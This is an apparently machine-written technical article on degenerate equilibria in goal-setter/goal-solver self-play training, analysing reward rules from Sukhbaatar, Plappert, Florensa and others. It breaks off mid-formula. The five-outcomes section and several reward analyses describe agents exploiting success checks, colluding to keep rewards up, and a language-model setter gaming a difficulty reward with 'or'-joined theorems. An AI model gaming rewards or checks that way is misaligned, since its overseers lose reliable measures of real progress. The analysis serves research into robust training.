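# Degenerate equilibria in self-play between goal-setting and goal-reaching agents

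## The game between a goal setter and a goal solver

Asymmetric self-play is a way of training a machine-learning agent without a human-written list of tasks. Two agents learn together: a setter, which proposes goals, and a solver, which tries to reach them. The designers want a skilled solver, and the setter is there to give it practice. Most designs reward the setter when the solver is slow or fails, so the setter should propose harder goals as the solver improves, creating a curriculum automatically. But the two agents can also settle into a degenerate equilibrium, a pattern in which both keep playing while the solver learns little or nothing useful.

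The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Policy-gradient training runs the policy many times, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. These adjustments are based only on actions the policy has tried. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as input, so one network can pursue many goals. A reward is sparse when the agent receives it only on reaching the goal, with nothing for getting closer.

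Sparse rewards are easy to specify, but a beginner that never reaches the goal gets no signal to learn from. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm directly on a mixture of pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks, and the policy made no progress. A solver that practised on a setter's goals learned all four tasks.

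### One round of play

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave the scheme its usual form and the agents their usual names, Alice for the setter and Bob for the solver. Alice and Bob have separate networks but control the same body in the same environment, one after the other.

1. The environment starts in some state, written s₀. Alice acts, with both the current state and s₀ as inputs.
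2. At some point Alice chooses a special action, STOP, and leaves the environment in a state sₜ.
3. Bob takes control and receives a target state as its goal.
4. Bob's turn ends when it reaches the target, or when the steps that the two agents share in the round run out.
5. Bob loses a little reward for every step it took, Alice gains if Bob took longer than Alice did, and training adjusts both policies.

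The scheme has two versions. In the repeat game, the environment resets to s₀ and Bob must reach sₜ, the state in which Alice stopped. In the reverse game, Bob starts from sₜ without a reset and must restore s₀. The repeat game therefore needs an environment that can be reset to its starting state, and the reverse game needs one in which an agent can undo nearly everything it does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat game for a test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, because rolling back down is far easier than climbing.

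A small maze illustrates the repeat and reverse games. A wall with a door divides the maze. A key switch opens and closes the door, and a light switch controls the light. In the dark, an agent sees only the glowing light switch. Suppose a round of the repeat game begins with the light off and the door closed. Alice turns on the light, finds the key switch, opens the door and stops. The maze resets, and Bob starts in the dark and has to reach the same final state, with the light on and the door open. Now suppose a round of the reverse game begins with the light on and the door closed. Alice opens the door, turns off the light and stops. Bob takes over in the dark and has to turn the light back on and close the door.

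Outside self-play, Bob had to learn a separate target task, which was to reach a flag on the far side of the wall. That task always began in the dark with the door closed, so Bob needed practice at turning lights on. In the reverse game, this practice comes from rounds that start lit, and in the repeat game, from rounds that start dark. When only 30 per cent of self-play rounds started dark, the reverse game worked well and the repeat game did poorly. At 50 per cent, the repeat game let Bob learn the target task much faster than practice on that task alone. The reward rule was the same throughout. Bob learned whatever skills the goals exercised, whether or not they were useful, and this dependence on the setter's choices causes most of the method's problems.

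The same experiments support training the setter rather than having it act at random. In one training run that Sukhbaatar and colleagues inspected, Alice at first touched none of the maze's objects, then one, and later two and three. A random Alice never used more than one. In a simpler environment, a corridor of 25 cells, a random Alice helped Bob somewhat early on but later held Bob back, because a random walk rarely gets far and Bob never saw a long trek.

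### Reaching a goal and naming a goal

Alice proposes a task by doing it, so the designers don't need a way to sample tasks, a format for communicating them, or a means of keeping their difficulty in range. Sukhbaatar and colleagues regard all three as hard problems in general. In the repeat game, at least one path to the goal must exist, because Alice reached it from the same start and with the same body as Bob. Plappert and colleagues call such a goal achievable. The reverse game has no such guarantee, because there may be no way back from sₜ to s₀.

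The drawback is that the setter can propose only what it has learned to do. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held et al., 2017) points out that as Bob's policy grows more complex, Alice has to learn an equally complex one to find a state where Bob still fails.

Other setters output the goal directly, without acting. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Held, Geng and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative network to produce goals of intermediate difficulty for the current solver. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) uses a setter that takes random noise and a requested difficulty and returns a goal. In one environment, the goal is a colour, and the solver moves around a furnished room and earns a reward when the average colour of a patch in the centre of its view is close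 to the goal. If no object in the room is the requested green, the solver might carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the line between them.

A setter of this kind can propose goals that a setter like Alice could not. It has no skill at moving through the room, so its goals are not limited by what it can do itself. It can also name a colour that no arrangement of the furniture will produce. Most colours it can name are like this, because even an expert could reach only a small part of the space of goals that the setter can express. Racanière and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties that a setter like Alice tends to combine. A goal is achievable if some policy has a chance of reaching it, even if the present solver cannot. (They call this validity, but Plappert and colleagues use "valid" for a goal that passes a few hand-written checks, such as whether some object has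 moved.) Feasibility is the probability that the present solver reaches the goal, and it changes as the solver learns. Coverage is how widely the setter's proposals spread over the possible goals. A setter can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A goal with a feasibility of zero may be unachievable, or it may be one that the solver should practise later, and the solver's failures alone do not show which.

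*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same game to language models, with one model as both setter and solver. As setter, the model writes a short Python program with an input, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the true output. As solver, the model predicts that output, and the interpreter checks the prediction. The solve rate is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The setter's reward is higher when the solve rate is lower, but zero when all attempts succeed or all fail.

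Language-model setters can also work the way Alice does. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the setter explores a simulated household or a set of phone-style applications, announces a task, carries it out and saves the final state. The environment then resets, and the solver gets a written description of the task but doesn't see how the setter did it. Apart from the written description, this is the repeat game.

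### What Go has and this game lacks

Self-play predates Alice and Bob, and its best-known successes are in games such as Go and chess, where a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The opponent in these games also changes as the program learns, but it does not set the task. The rules of Go define a win before training begins, and neither player can alter them. Racanière and colleagues note that in such games the opponent and the map may vary but "the ultimate goal of winning is fixed". A player that wins more often against a strong opponent has therefore become better at what its designers wanted.

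A high score for the setter is harder to interpret. The setter may have found a goal just beyond the solver's present skill, one that is impossible to reach, or one that is difficult but pointless. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips, which would be challenging and novel but of no benefit to a passenger.

Fixed rules remove only part of the problem. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that ordinary self-play assumes an agent that beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where a player that learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors improves at each step but ends where it began. This kind of cycling can also happen between a setter and a solver, and it should be distinguished from getting stuck.

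### Equilibrium and degenerate equilibrium

Sukhbaatar and colleagues define an equilibrium as a pair of policies in which neither Alice nor Bob can do better unless the other changes. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) uses the same definition for a teacher that sets traffic scenarios and a student that has to get through them. Both papers prove that equilibrium has desirable properties. In the Alice and Bob case, the proof shows that Bob, at equilibrium, can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps.

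The proof assumes a finite number of states, deterministic transitions, starting states that cover the whole space, a reset or perfect reversibility, and policies stored as tables. It also assumes that each agent can switch to any better policy, however different from its present one. Suppose that Bob is slow at some task that Alice never sets. Alice could then increase her reward by setting it, so the pair is not at equilibrium. This argument fails when training changes policies only a little at a time, because Alice may have no way to discover that task through small changes. The pair can then be at a local equilibrium, which small changes cannot improve although a larger change could. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that with small updates the guarantee covers only the tasks that Alice has some chance of setting, and they offer no guarantee when neural networks replace the tables.

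An equilibrium is degenerate, then, when neither agent's training moves play away from it and the solver learns little or nothing useful while it lasts. Both conditions matter. A snapshot from the start of the maze run described above, when Alice touched nothing, would have looked hopeless, but training moved on from that stage. Play that has stopped changing because Bob can do everything is also an equilibrium, but a successful one.

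An experiment by Florensa and colleagues distinguishes a degenerate equilibrium from slow learning. They applied the Alice and Bob scheme to a maze in which Bob had to reach one fixed goal from wherever Alice stopped. Bob at first learned faster than a comparison policy that practised from random starting points, but then stalled and never learned to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starting points.

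To show how this could happen, they built a toy version with an artificial Bob that could return to the goal from anywhere within a certain radius. Within ten rounds of training, Alice had settled just outside that radius, where the reward was highest. They then enlarged the radius, as if Bob had improved. Bob could now return from Alice's spot faster than Alice could get there, so Alice earned zero, and any small change in its behaviour would also have earned zero. With no difference in reward to learn from, Alice stayed where it was. Sukhbaatar and colleagues rejected an analysis of this kind because it needs a sudden jump in Bob's skill, which they think is unlikely in practice. That objection is fair for the toy version but weaker for the maze result, where Bob learned at its own pace, although the maze experiment used a type of policy for Alice that tends to settle on a single direction.

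In an unstable game, by contrast, the agents keep changing their behavior without making lasting progress. The solver might learn new goals but forget old ones, so the setter returns to the old goals and earns its reward again. Plappert and colleagues guard against forgetting by having each agent play a fifth of its games against past versions of the other.

The agents' own rewards don't reliably show which of these is happening. Alice earns exactly zero at the ideal equilibrium of the 2017 proof, because Bob matches Alice everywhere, but the stuck Alice in the toy example also earns exactly zero. Telling the cases apart requires testing the solver on goals that neither agent chose. Plappert and colleagues do this with hand-designed tasks, and Racanière and colleagues use a fixed set of test goals.

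### Five degenerate outcomes

Degenerate play takes several forms, and the reward rule that prevents one of them may invite another.

- Trivial goals: Alice stops at once, or moves nothing, and Bob has nothing to do.
- Impossible goals: the setter asks for a colour that nothing in the room can produce. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes the same failure in setters that design whole environments purely to defeat the solver, which often turn out unsolvable.
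- Narrow goals: the setter keeps to one kind. With a simulated swimming worm, Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw Alice develop a preferred direction and mostly teach Bob to move that way.
- Collusion: both agents keep their rewards up through a pattern that demands no new skill. A hypothetical case is a Bob that dawdles over an easy goal, so that Alice profits from the delay and never sets a harder one.
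- Exploiting the simulator or the success check: the goal counts as reached although the intended task was not done. In the reverse game on the maze, Bob has to match only what was visible at the start. If the round began in the dark, switching the light off is enough, and the door can stay as Alice left it. That is a gap in the check, which an agent might or might not come to rely on.

Trivial and impossible goals deprive the solver of a learning signal for the same arithmetical reason. Many current systems have the solver attempt each goal several times and learn from the differences in reward between attempts. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, for G independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. With eight attempts, it happens less than 1 per cent of the time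 for a goal that the solver reaches half the time, but about 92 per cent of the time for a goal that it reaches, or misses, once in a hundred tries.

Rewarding a setter for goals of middling difficulty does not make it safe, because narrow goals, collusion and exploits can all produce a middling solve rate. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write theorems for a second model to prove, and rewarded it for theorems that the solver proved only some of the time. When they removed a third model that judged the quality of the theorems, over 80 per cent of the statements came to have conclusions made up of several claims joined by "or". The solver could still prove some of these statements, but they did not help it with the problems it was meant to learn.

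## Paying the setter for the solver's time

The original Alice and Bob scheme measures difficulty by the clock and makes no use of a solve rate. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reward both agents according to the number of steps they took. In the revised version of their paper, the rewards for one round are:

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice took, including the one on which it chose STOP, and t_B is the number Bob took. The "max" keeps Alice's reward from going below zero when Bob takes fewer steps. The constant γ scales both rewards to a size comparable with the reward for the separate target task, but does not affect which goals give Alice the most reward.

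The two agents share an allowance of t_Max steps. If Bob fails, it has used up everything that Alice left over, so t_B = t_Max − t_A. Putting this into Alice's reward gives the payment for a failure:

R_A = γ max(0, t_Max − 2t_A)

When Bob fails, each step Alice takes lowers her reward twice, because it adds to t_A and leaves Bob one step fewer. Among the tasks Bob cannot do, the shortest therefore gives Alice the largest reward. A task that takes her half the allowance or more gives her no reward, whether or not Bob succeeds, because Bob has too few steps left to take longer than she did.

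In the maze with the light switch and the door, t_Max was 80 and γ was 0.1. With these settings, some typical rounds would give the following rewards.

| What happens | t_A | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob is as quick as Alice on a long task | 20 | 19 | 0 | −1.9 |
| Bob completes a short task slowly | 5 | 45 | 4 | −4.5 |
| Bob fails a short task | 5 | 75 | 7 | −7.5 |
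| Bob fails a longer task | 20 | 60 | 4 | −6 |
| Bob fails a task that took Alice half the round | 40 | 40 | 0 | −4 |

Alice can be rewarded even when Bob succeeds. She gets the same reward for a 5-step task that Bob completes in 45 steps as for a 20-step task that he fails. Training raises Alice's average reward over many rounds, so how often Bob fails also matters. Suppose Bob fails a 5-step task half the time and otherwise does it as quickly as Alice. Her average reward for that task is 3.5, less than the 4 she gets for a 20-step task that Bob always fails. If Bob failed the short task 60 per cent of the time, her average reward for it would be 4.2, making it the better choice.

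Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot complete, which should be just beyond his current ability. But "simplest" means quickest for Alice, and a quick task may still be far beyond Bob. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* warns that measuring difficulty by time may work badly in robotics, where states and actions are continuous. In one of its test tasks, a robot arm must put a key in a lock and turn it. The movement is short, but a policy trained directly from random starting positions succeeded only about 2 per cent of the time, mostly when the key was already almost in place.

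In the first version of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' paper, Bob got a fresh allowance of t_Max steps, so Alice's reward when Bob failed was γ(t_Max − t_A), or 7.5, 6 and 4 for tasks that took Alice 5, 20 and 40 steps. Sharing the allowance makes Alice's reward much smaller when Bob fails a long task. It also means that Bob can run out of time on a goal that Alice reached. If Alice takes 50 steps, Bob has only 30 left and needs a shorter route. Alice gets no reward for such a goal, but no rule prevents it from setting one.

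### Why Bob should be fast at equilibrium

Sukhbaatar and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, Bob moves between any two states in the fewest possible steps. Their proof starts from Bob's policy table, which has a separate entry for every pair of starting and target states. Bob can therefore get faster on one pair without getting slower on another, and some policy is fastest on all pairs at once. That policy is Bob's best choice whatever Alice does.

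At equilibrium, Bob must be as fast as possible on every task that Alice sometimes sets, or it could gain by switching to the fastest policy. Bob then needs no more steps than Alice did, so Alice gets zero reward for all of these tasks. Bob must also be as fast as possible on the tasks that Alice never sets. If it were slower on one of them, Alice could gain by taking the quickest route to that task's target and stopping there.

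That last step assumes that Alice can switch policies freely, since it must abandon its current behavior and carry out a complete new sequence of moves, perhaps one it has never tried. Policy-gradient training does not change a policy that abruptly.

Each of the other assumptions closes a particular gap:

- Finite states and tables let Bob improve on one task at a time. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so learning one may spoil another.
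- Deterministic transitions mean that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a slippery floor, Alice might slide to a distant spot in 3 steps by luck, and a faultless Bob might need 20 to get there. Alice could also profit from chance when the two agents were equally good on average. If Bob were 4 steps slower in half the rounds and 4 steps faster in the rest, Alice would earn 0.4 in the slow rounds and zero in the fast ones, for an average of 0.2.
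- Resets or perfect reversibility ensure that Bob can match Alice's time. Otherwise, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues point out, one task may be so much harder to undo than to do that Alice should set nothing else.
- Starting states must cover the whole space because Alice can only set tasks that begin where the environment sometimes starts. If every round of the repeat game began in the same corner, Bob would learn only journeys from that corner.

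Without reversibility, the pair can be at a full equilibrium while Bob is still slow at many tasks, even if Alice is free to switch to any of them. Suppose that in the reverse game Alice steps off a ledge and stops, so that t_A is 2, and the shortest way back up takes 30 steps. With the maze settings, Alice earns 2.8 every round, however good Bob becomes. Alice would gain only by switching to a task on which Bob took at least 29 steps longer than Alice did.

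Because Alice and Bob share the time allowed for each round, Alice gets no reward for setting a goal whose fastest route takes half the round or more, even when Bob has no idea how to reach it. In the maze, she therefore has no incentive to find Bob's weak spots on tasks of 40 steps or more. The proof leaves out this restriction. The STOP step counts toward Alice's time but not Bob's, so Bob can take one step more than the best route without Alice getting any reward.

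### Stopping at once

The simplest worry about the scheme is that Alice will learn to stop immediately. In the repeat game, Bob's target would then be the state it is already in, so it would finish in zero steps. Both would get a reward of zero, the highest possible for Bob and the lowest possible for Alice. Alice would earn more by setting any task that Bob does slowly, as long as the task is short enough to earn a reward. Stopping at once is therefore not a full equilibrium while such tasks remain.

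Because Alice's reward has a floor of zero, she is not penalised for an unsuccessful attempt. Suppose she wanders for 20 steps and ends up somewhere Bob can reach in 5. Without the floor, she would score −1.5, compared with −0.1 for stopping at once, so training would favour stopping. With the floor, she scores zero either way.

Training could still leave Alice stopping immediately if Alice rarely tries anything else. If Alice chose STOP with a probability of 99 per cent at every step, it would make at least five moves before stopping about once in ten billion rounds. At 10 per cent, it would do so in more than half of all rounds. Early in training, Alice has a strong incentive to move, because Bob may fail to reproduce even a single move, which gives Alice a reward of 7.6, almost the maximum. The risk is greater later on, when Bob can handle everything close to the start and Alice has to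 go further to get any reward. In every experiment except the corridor, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also gave the agents an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their action probabilities spread out, which makes it harder for them to settle on a single action.

At the intended end state, Bob is fast at every task, so Alice's reward is always zero. The proof specifies Bob's behaviour there but leaves Alice's open, because Alice gets the same reward whether it sets long journeys, repeats one task forever or stops at once. This does no harm when Bob's policy is stored in a table, since the entries for unused tasks don't change. If Bob is a neural network, it might lose a skill while practising something else. The forgotten task would then reward Alice again, but Alice would discover this only if it still set that task occasionally. If every round gives zero reward, only the entropy bonus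 still changes Alice's policy, and it pushes Alice towards random actions. The reward can therefore direct Alice to Bob's weaknesses while they exist, but it gives Alice no reason to keep Bob in practice afterwards.

### Learning in the corridor and the maze

The corridor of 25 cells nearly meets the proof's conditions. It has few states, moves have predictable effects, an agent can retrace its steps, and both agents used tabular policies. The agents played the reverse game and learned by policy gradient, so the only unmet condition was a free choice among policies. To test Bob, Sukhbaatar and colleagues picked a starting cell and a target cell at random, and Bob had to walk to the target and choose "stop" there within 30 steps.

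Besides the random Alice, the experiments compared self-play with two alternatives. Plain policy gradient on the test task learned slowly because successes were very rare at first. A count-based bonus, which gives an agent extra reward for visiting cells it has rarely visited, helped a great deal. Self-play eventually did about as well.

The random Alice's walks usually fell short of the average distance in the test. It moved left or right with equal probability for 30 steps, which typically leaves a walker only five or six cells from its start. Two cells picked at random from the corridor are more than eight cells apart on average and can be as many as 24 apart. The trained Alice also began with short walks, because its policy started out random, but it went further as Bob improved.

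Matching the count-based bonus is a respectable result, since Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried eleven strengths of the bonus and kept the best. They also saw similar patterns over a wide range of learning rates. But the corridor is an easy place for Alice to learn. It has only two directions, and once Bob masters a walk of seven cells, for example, Alice can find its next rewarded task by walking one cell further.

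The way the agents share time could matter a great deal in such a corridor. If each agent has its own 30 steps, Alice gets a reward when the solver fails, even if Alice has walked from one end to the other. If they share 30 steps, Alice gets no reward for walks of 14 moves or more, which make up the longer half of the possible journeys.

The maze is a harder test, because it changes from round to round and both agents need neural networks. In the single run that Sukhbaatar and colleagues inspected closely, Alice progressed from tasks with no objects to tasks with three in overlapping stages, setting fewer one-object tasks as two-object tasks began to appear. Both agents' rewards followed these changes closely. Alice also took more and more steps before handing over to Bob.

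The growth in Alice's time is good evidence that the reward was working as intended. Each extra step reduces Alice's reward, so Alice has little incentive to take longer while short tasks still earn reward. A longer t_A suggests that Bob had learned the short tasks and that Alice needed longer ones to earn reward. However, this was only one run, and Bob practised the target task between rounds of self-play, so Bob's progress did not come from Alice's goals alone.

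The learning curves also depend on what one counts. Outside the corridor, Sukhbaatar and colleagues count only the rounds of the target task that Bob needed and leave out self-play, because it uses no outside reward. This makes sense when the target task is hard to run or score. But when the main constraint is computing time in a simulator, it understates the resources used, because a step of self-play takes about as much computing time as any other.

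An experiment with the strategy game StarCraft suggests that Alice's goals can be useful even if they take far fewer steps than the target task. That task was to produce as many marines (soldiers) as possible in 200 steps, which first required mining minerals and building a barracks. In self-play, Bob had to match or exceed Alice's minerals and its number of units and buildings of each type. Alice and Bob shared 200 steps, so Alice was rewarded only for positions that it reached in fewer than 100. Bob nevertheless learned the target task much faster than an agent that practised only that task, and it finished ahead of an agent with a count-based bonus. Self-play kept its advantage when the researchers lengthened the game to 300 steps.

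### Whether Bob can outrun Alice

The objection about a sudden jump in Bob's skill appears in a footnote to the revised paper, where Sukhbaatar and colleagues respond to a claim that their scheme is inherently unstable. They attribute the analysis behind the claim to *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but the first version of that paper, from May 2017, does not contain that analysis. It says only that the asymmetry between the agents "could lead to biased exploration".

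The analysis is in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, which Florensa, Held and three colleagues published two months later. The paper argues that Alice gets stuck, which is a different problem from instability.

In the toy example, Alice earned nothing once the artificial Bob's radius was suddenly enlarged, but this result also depends on how fast the two agents move. Suppose Alice moves at speed v_A and Bob at speed v_B. If Alice stops at a distance d from the start, within Bob's radius, Bob takes d/v_B − d/v_A longer than Alice. If Bob is slower than Alice, this difference is positive and grows with distance, so Alice earns more by going further out and can find its way to the new edge. Alice gets stuck only if Bob is at least as fast as Alice throughout the newly added area. A Bob that learned gradually would probably be slow to reach new places at first, and Alice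 would earn reward during that period, which supports Sukhbaatar and colleagues' reply.

How suddenly the edge must jump to leave Alice behind, however, depends on how widely Alice's attempts are spread. Suppose Alice's stopping distances follow a normal distribution around the old edge, with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the edge moves out by half a metre, about 16 per cent of Alice's attempts still end beyond it, and the rewards for those attempts can train Alice to stop farther out. If the edge moves out by two metres, only about 3 in 100,000 attempts end beyond it, so Alice could play tens of thousands of rounds without earning a reward. Training also tends to narrow the spread as Alice settles on a spot that earns high rewards, so a steadily improving Bob could leave Alice behind without a sudden jump.

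In their maze experiment, Florensa and colleagues trained Bob with Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They report that Alice still often got stuck because Bob could already return from every starting point Alice found. Their wording leaves unclear whether Bob succeeded from at most 40 per cent of the starting points in the maze or failed from more than 40 per cent. On either reading, Bob never learned to reach the goal from at least 40 per cent of them.

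A small change in a policy can also greatly change what Bob can do. When Florensa and colleagues trained policies from random starting points in the same maze, some learned to move in the same direction from everywhere, because their few early successes had all come from one side of the goal. That generalisation was wrong, but a correct one from equally few examples might extend Bob's range just as quickly.

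They considered two simple remedies, making Alice's actions more random and resetting Alice to a random policy. They expected neither to work on a realistic task, where Alice has to keep pace with Bob's growing skill. The random Alice's poor results in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' maze support this expectation.

A later version of *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports less discouraging results for self-play. A simulated four-legged robot had to move to any chosen point, either in an open space or in a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, self-play did better than practice on goals drawn at random from the whole space and better than a reward based on distance from the goal, but worse than the paper's own goal generator. The learning curves also leave out Alice's practice, which took as many rounds as Bob's, so self-play used at least twice as many rounds as they show.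 Both these experiments and the earlier maze experiment come from researchers proposing a rival method, but the robot results do not suggest that self-play is bound to break down.

The claim of inherent instability is therefore too strong, but the cause of the maze result remains uncertain. One possible cause is the reward, which is zero wherever Bob is faster than Alice. The other is Alice's policy, which sampled movements from a bell curve around a single value and so tended to go in one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues avoided such policies by dividing continuous movements into separate options, five for the car in the valley and nine for each joint of the swimming worm, yet the worm's Alice still came to favor one direction. Repeating the maze experiment with separate options for Alice, and recording how often Alice's reward was exactly zero, would help tell the two causes apart.

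## Trivial goals, validity checks and reward shaping

In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' scheme, Alice gets no reward or penalty for setting a trivial goal, and Bob still has to attempt it. For their robot-arm system, Plappert and colleagues wrote checks that discard some goals before Bob attempts them. They also replaced Alice's reward based on Bob's time with a few fixed amounts, including a small one for any goal that passes the checks.

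The arm has a two-fingered gripper and works at a simulated table. Most experiments use one or two blocks, and the largest uses up to ten objects of assorted shapes. An episode starts with the objects in random positions and Alice and Bob in separate copies of the scene. Alice controls the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 with blocks and 250 with the assorted objects, and the final arrangement of the objects becomes Bob's goal. Alice can set up to five goals in an episode. Each can build on the last, so a tower of two blocks can become a tower of three.

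### Three checks on a goal

Alice has no STOP action here, so it cannot end its turn immediately, but it can still set a trivial goal by moving the arm for 100 steps without touching any object. Bob's goal is then the arrangement it starts with. The system counts a goal as reached when every object is close enough to its target, so Bob succeeds without acting and learns nothing.

The checks run in this order:

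1. Has any object moved? If not, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
2. Are all the objects on the table? If not, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. Is any object outside the placement area, which is the space that the gripper can reach and the camera can see? If so, the goal is still valid and Bob still attempts it, but Alice pays a penalty.

The first check counts a movement only if it exceeds the error that the success test allows, about 4 cm for position, so a valid goal is never one that Bob has already reached. But a goal just beyond that margin is nearly as trivial. In a scene with ten objects, Alice can push one object 5 cm and leave the other nine alone, and the goal still passes all three checks. Whether Alice sets harder goals than that depends on its reward.

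The first two checks are filters, since Bob never practises on the goals they reject. The third only changes what Alice earns.

Plappert and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their method as discovering goals "without any human priors". Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, 2024) reused the game with a different arm and a single 5 cm cube. They penalised Alice for goals outside a workspace 35 cm in each direction, and they describe such a penalty as a hand-crafted prior on Alice's goals. That description also fits the original system. Its designers did not tell Alice to lift or stack objects, but they did discourage goals that left the objects unmoved, spilled them off the table or placed them in distant corners.

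### What Alice's reward encourages

Alice receives 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails to reach it, and loses 3 if an object lies outside the placement area. An invalid goal earns 0.

| Alice's goal | Bob's attempt | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | None | 0 |
| Valid, inside the area | Success | 1 |
| Valid, inside the area | Failure | 6 |
| Valid, outside the area | Success | −2 |
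| Valid, outside the area | Failure | 3 |

The point Alice earns for a valid goal matters most when Bob has become good at everything. Under the time-based reward, Alice would then earn zero whether it set a long task or did nothing. With the validity point, it still earns 1 for moving an object and 0 for idling, so it has an incentive to keep playing. But it has no incentive to build a tower rather than nudge an object if Bob can do both.

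This advantage may be smaller in practice. In the published pseudocode, the program exits the loop when a goal is invalid, before it stores Alice's turn as training data. If the real program did the same, Alice never learned from its idle turns. Every stored turn would include the same 1 point, which would have little effect because policy-gradient training responds to differences from the expected reward. However, pseudocode is often simplified, and the reward table lists a 0 for invalid goals.

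For goals inside the area, let p be the probability that Bob fails. Alice's average reward is 1 + 5p, which is highest when Bob has no chance at all. For goals outside the area, let q be the probability that Bob fails. The average reward is then 1 − 3 + 5q, or −2 + 5q. Going outside pays better when

−2 + 5q > 1 + 5p, which means q − p > 0.6.

If Bob fails 10 per cent of the goals inside the area and 80 per cent of those outside, Alice earns an average of 1.5 by staying inside and 2 by going outside, despite the penalty. Such a gap in failure rates is conceivable because Bob would have practised less outside the area, and a shove can send an object where the gripper can no longer correct its position.

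The penalty reliably deters Alice from leaving the area only while Bob is weak. Since q cannot exceed 1, going outside cannot raise her expected reward until p falls below 0.4. After that, each improvement in Bob's play inside the area makes going outside relatively more attractive. A penalty of 5 or more would remove the incentive, because Alice would then earn no more from Bob's certain failure outside than from his certain success inside. This is an inference from the published rules, and Plappert and colleagues do not report that Alice learned to leave the area on purpose.

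### Goals that Bob never attempts

The five-goal episode creates a second gap in the reward. When Bob fails a goal, the system skips Bob's remaining turns and counts them as failures, while Alice continues to set goals. Alice therefore earns the full 6 points for every later valid goal inside the area, even though Bob never attempts it, and the reward is the same whether Alice pushes one block 5 cm or builds a tower.

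If Bob has a 20 per cent chance of failing each goal it attempts, the fifth goal goes untested in 59 per cent of full-length episodes. With a 50 per cent chance, it goes untested in 94 per cent. Alice probably could not exploit this by switching to easy goals right after a failure, because its inputs cover the arm and the objects but not Bob's result. A more likely effect is a noisier training signal, because the reward for late goals often does not depend on their difficulty.

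The rule could also make an early failure worth much more than 5 points. Suppose that training credits each of Alice's turns with the rewards from later turns in the episode, and that Bob fails 20 per cent of the goals inside the area. If Bob reaches the first goal, Alice can expect about 12 points from the other four, but if he fails it, she gets 24 from them. Adding the 5 points for the failure itself to this difference makes a first-turn failure worth about 17 points. Setting only the first goal outside the area would then benefit Alice if it raised Bob's chance of failing that goal by as little as 18 percentage points, compared with 60 in the calculation for a single goal.

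Two features of the game work against this. Training discounts later rewards, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 82 per cent of its value. Objects also stay where Alice left them, so if Alice pushed an object beyond its own reach, it would lose another 3 points on every later goal. The pseudocode stores each turn as a separate record, so it is unclear whether later rewards count toward earlier turns at all. As with the penalty, these incentives follow from the rules, and nobody has reported Alice acting on them.

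In an experiment with one goal per episode, Bob attempted every valid goal, so no goal was rewarded without being tested. But Bob learned the test tasks much more slowly and less steadily than with five goals. This is indirect evidence that any harm from untested goals was smaller than the benefit of longer episodes, which Plappert and colleagues suggest may come from Bob learning about the scene over several attempts. They did not test removing the validity checks, the point for validity or the out-of-area penalty, so how much each contributed is unknown.

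### Bob's failures compared with Bob's time

Plappert and colleagues tested their main simplification, which was to ignore how long Bob takes when rewarding Alice. They gave Alice the time-based reward instead in their best configuration, with γ set to 0.01, and performance was very similar.

The two rewards differ less in this comparison than they appear to. Alice's turn with blocks always lasts 100 steps, so t_A is constant and she loses the original incentive to choose tasks she can do quickly. With one block and 200 steps for Bob, Alice would earn nothing if Bob finished within 100 steps, rising to 1 point if he used all 200. Both rewards therefore favour much the same goals, those that Bob fails or barely reaches.

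Both versions also trained Bob to imitate Alice's path to goals that Bob had failed to reach. Without this imitation, Bob learned none of the test tasks. Learning by imitation could hide weaknesses in either reward. Plappert and colleagues do not report how often Alice's goals in this comparison were trivial, invalid or outside the area, and they caution that the comparison with the 2017 system is not direct.

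### Paying the setter only for slow successes

A setter can also earn reward when the solver succeeds, provided the success takes enough effort. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to grid puzzles in which an agent finds keys, opens doors and moves obstacles to reach an object. The layout changes every episode. The setter chooses a tile without moving through the grid itself, and the solver must change what is on that tile, for example by stepping onto it or picking up the key there. Because every goal requires a change, none is already met at the start of an episode.

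The setter's reward depends on t⁺, the number of steps the solver took to reach the goal, and on a threshold t*:

r = +α if t⁺ ≥ t*

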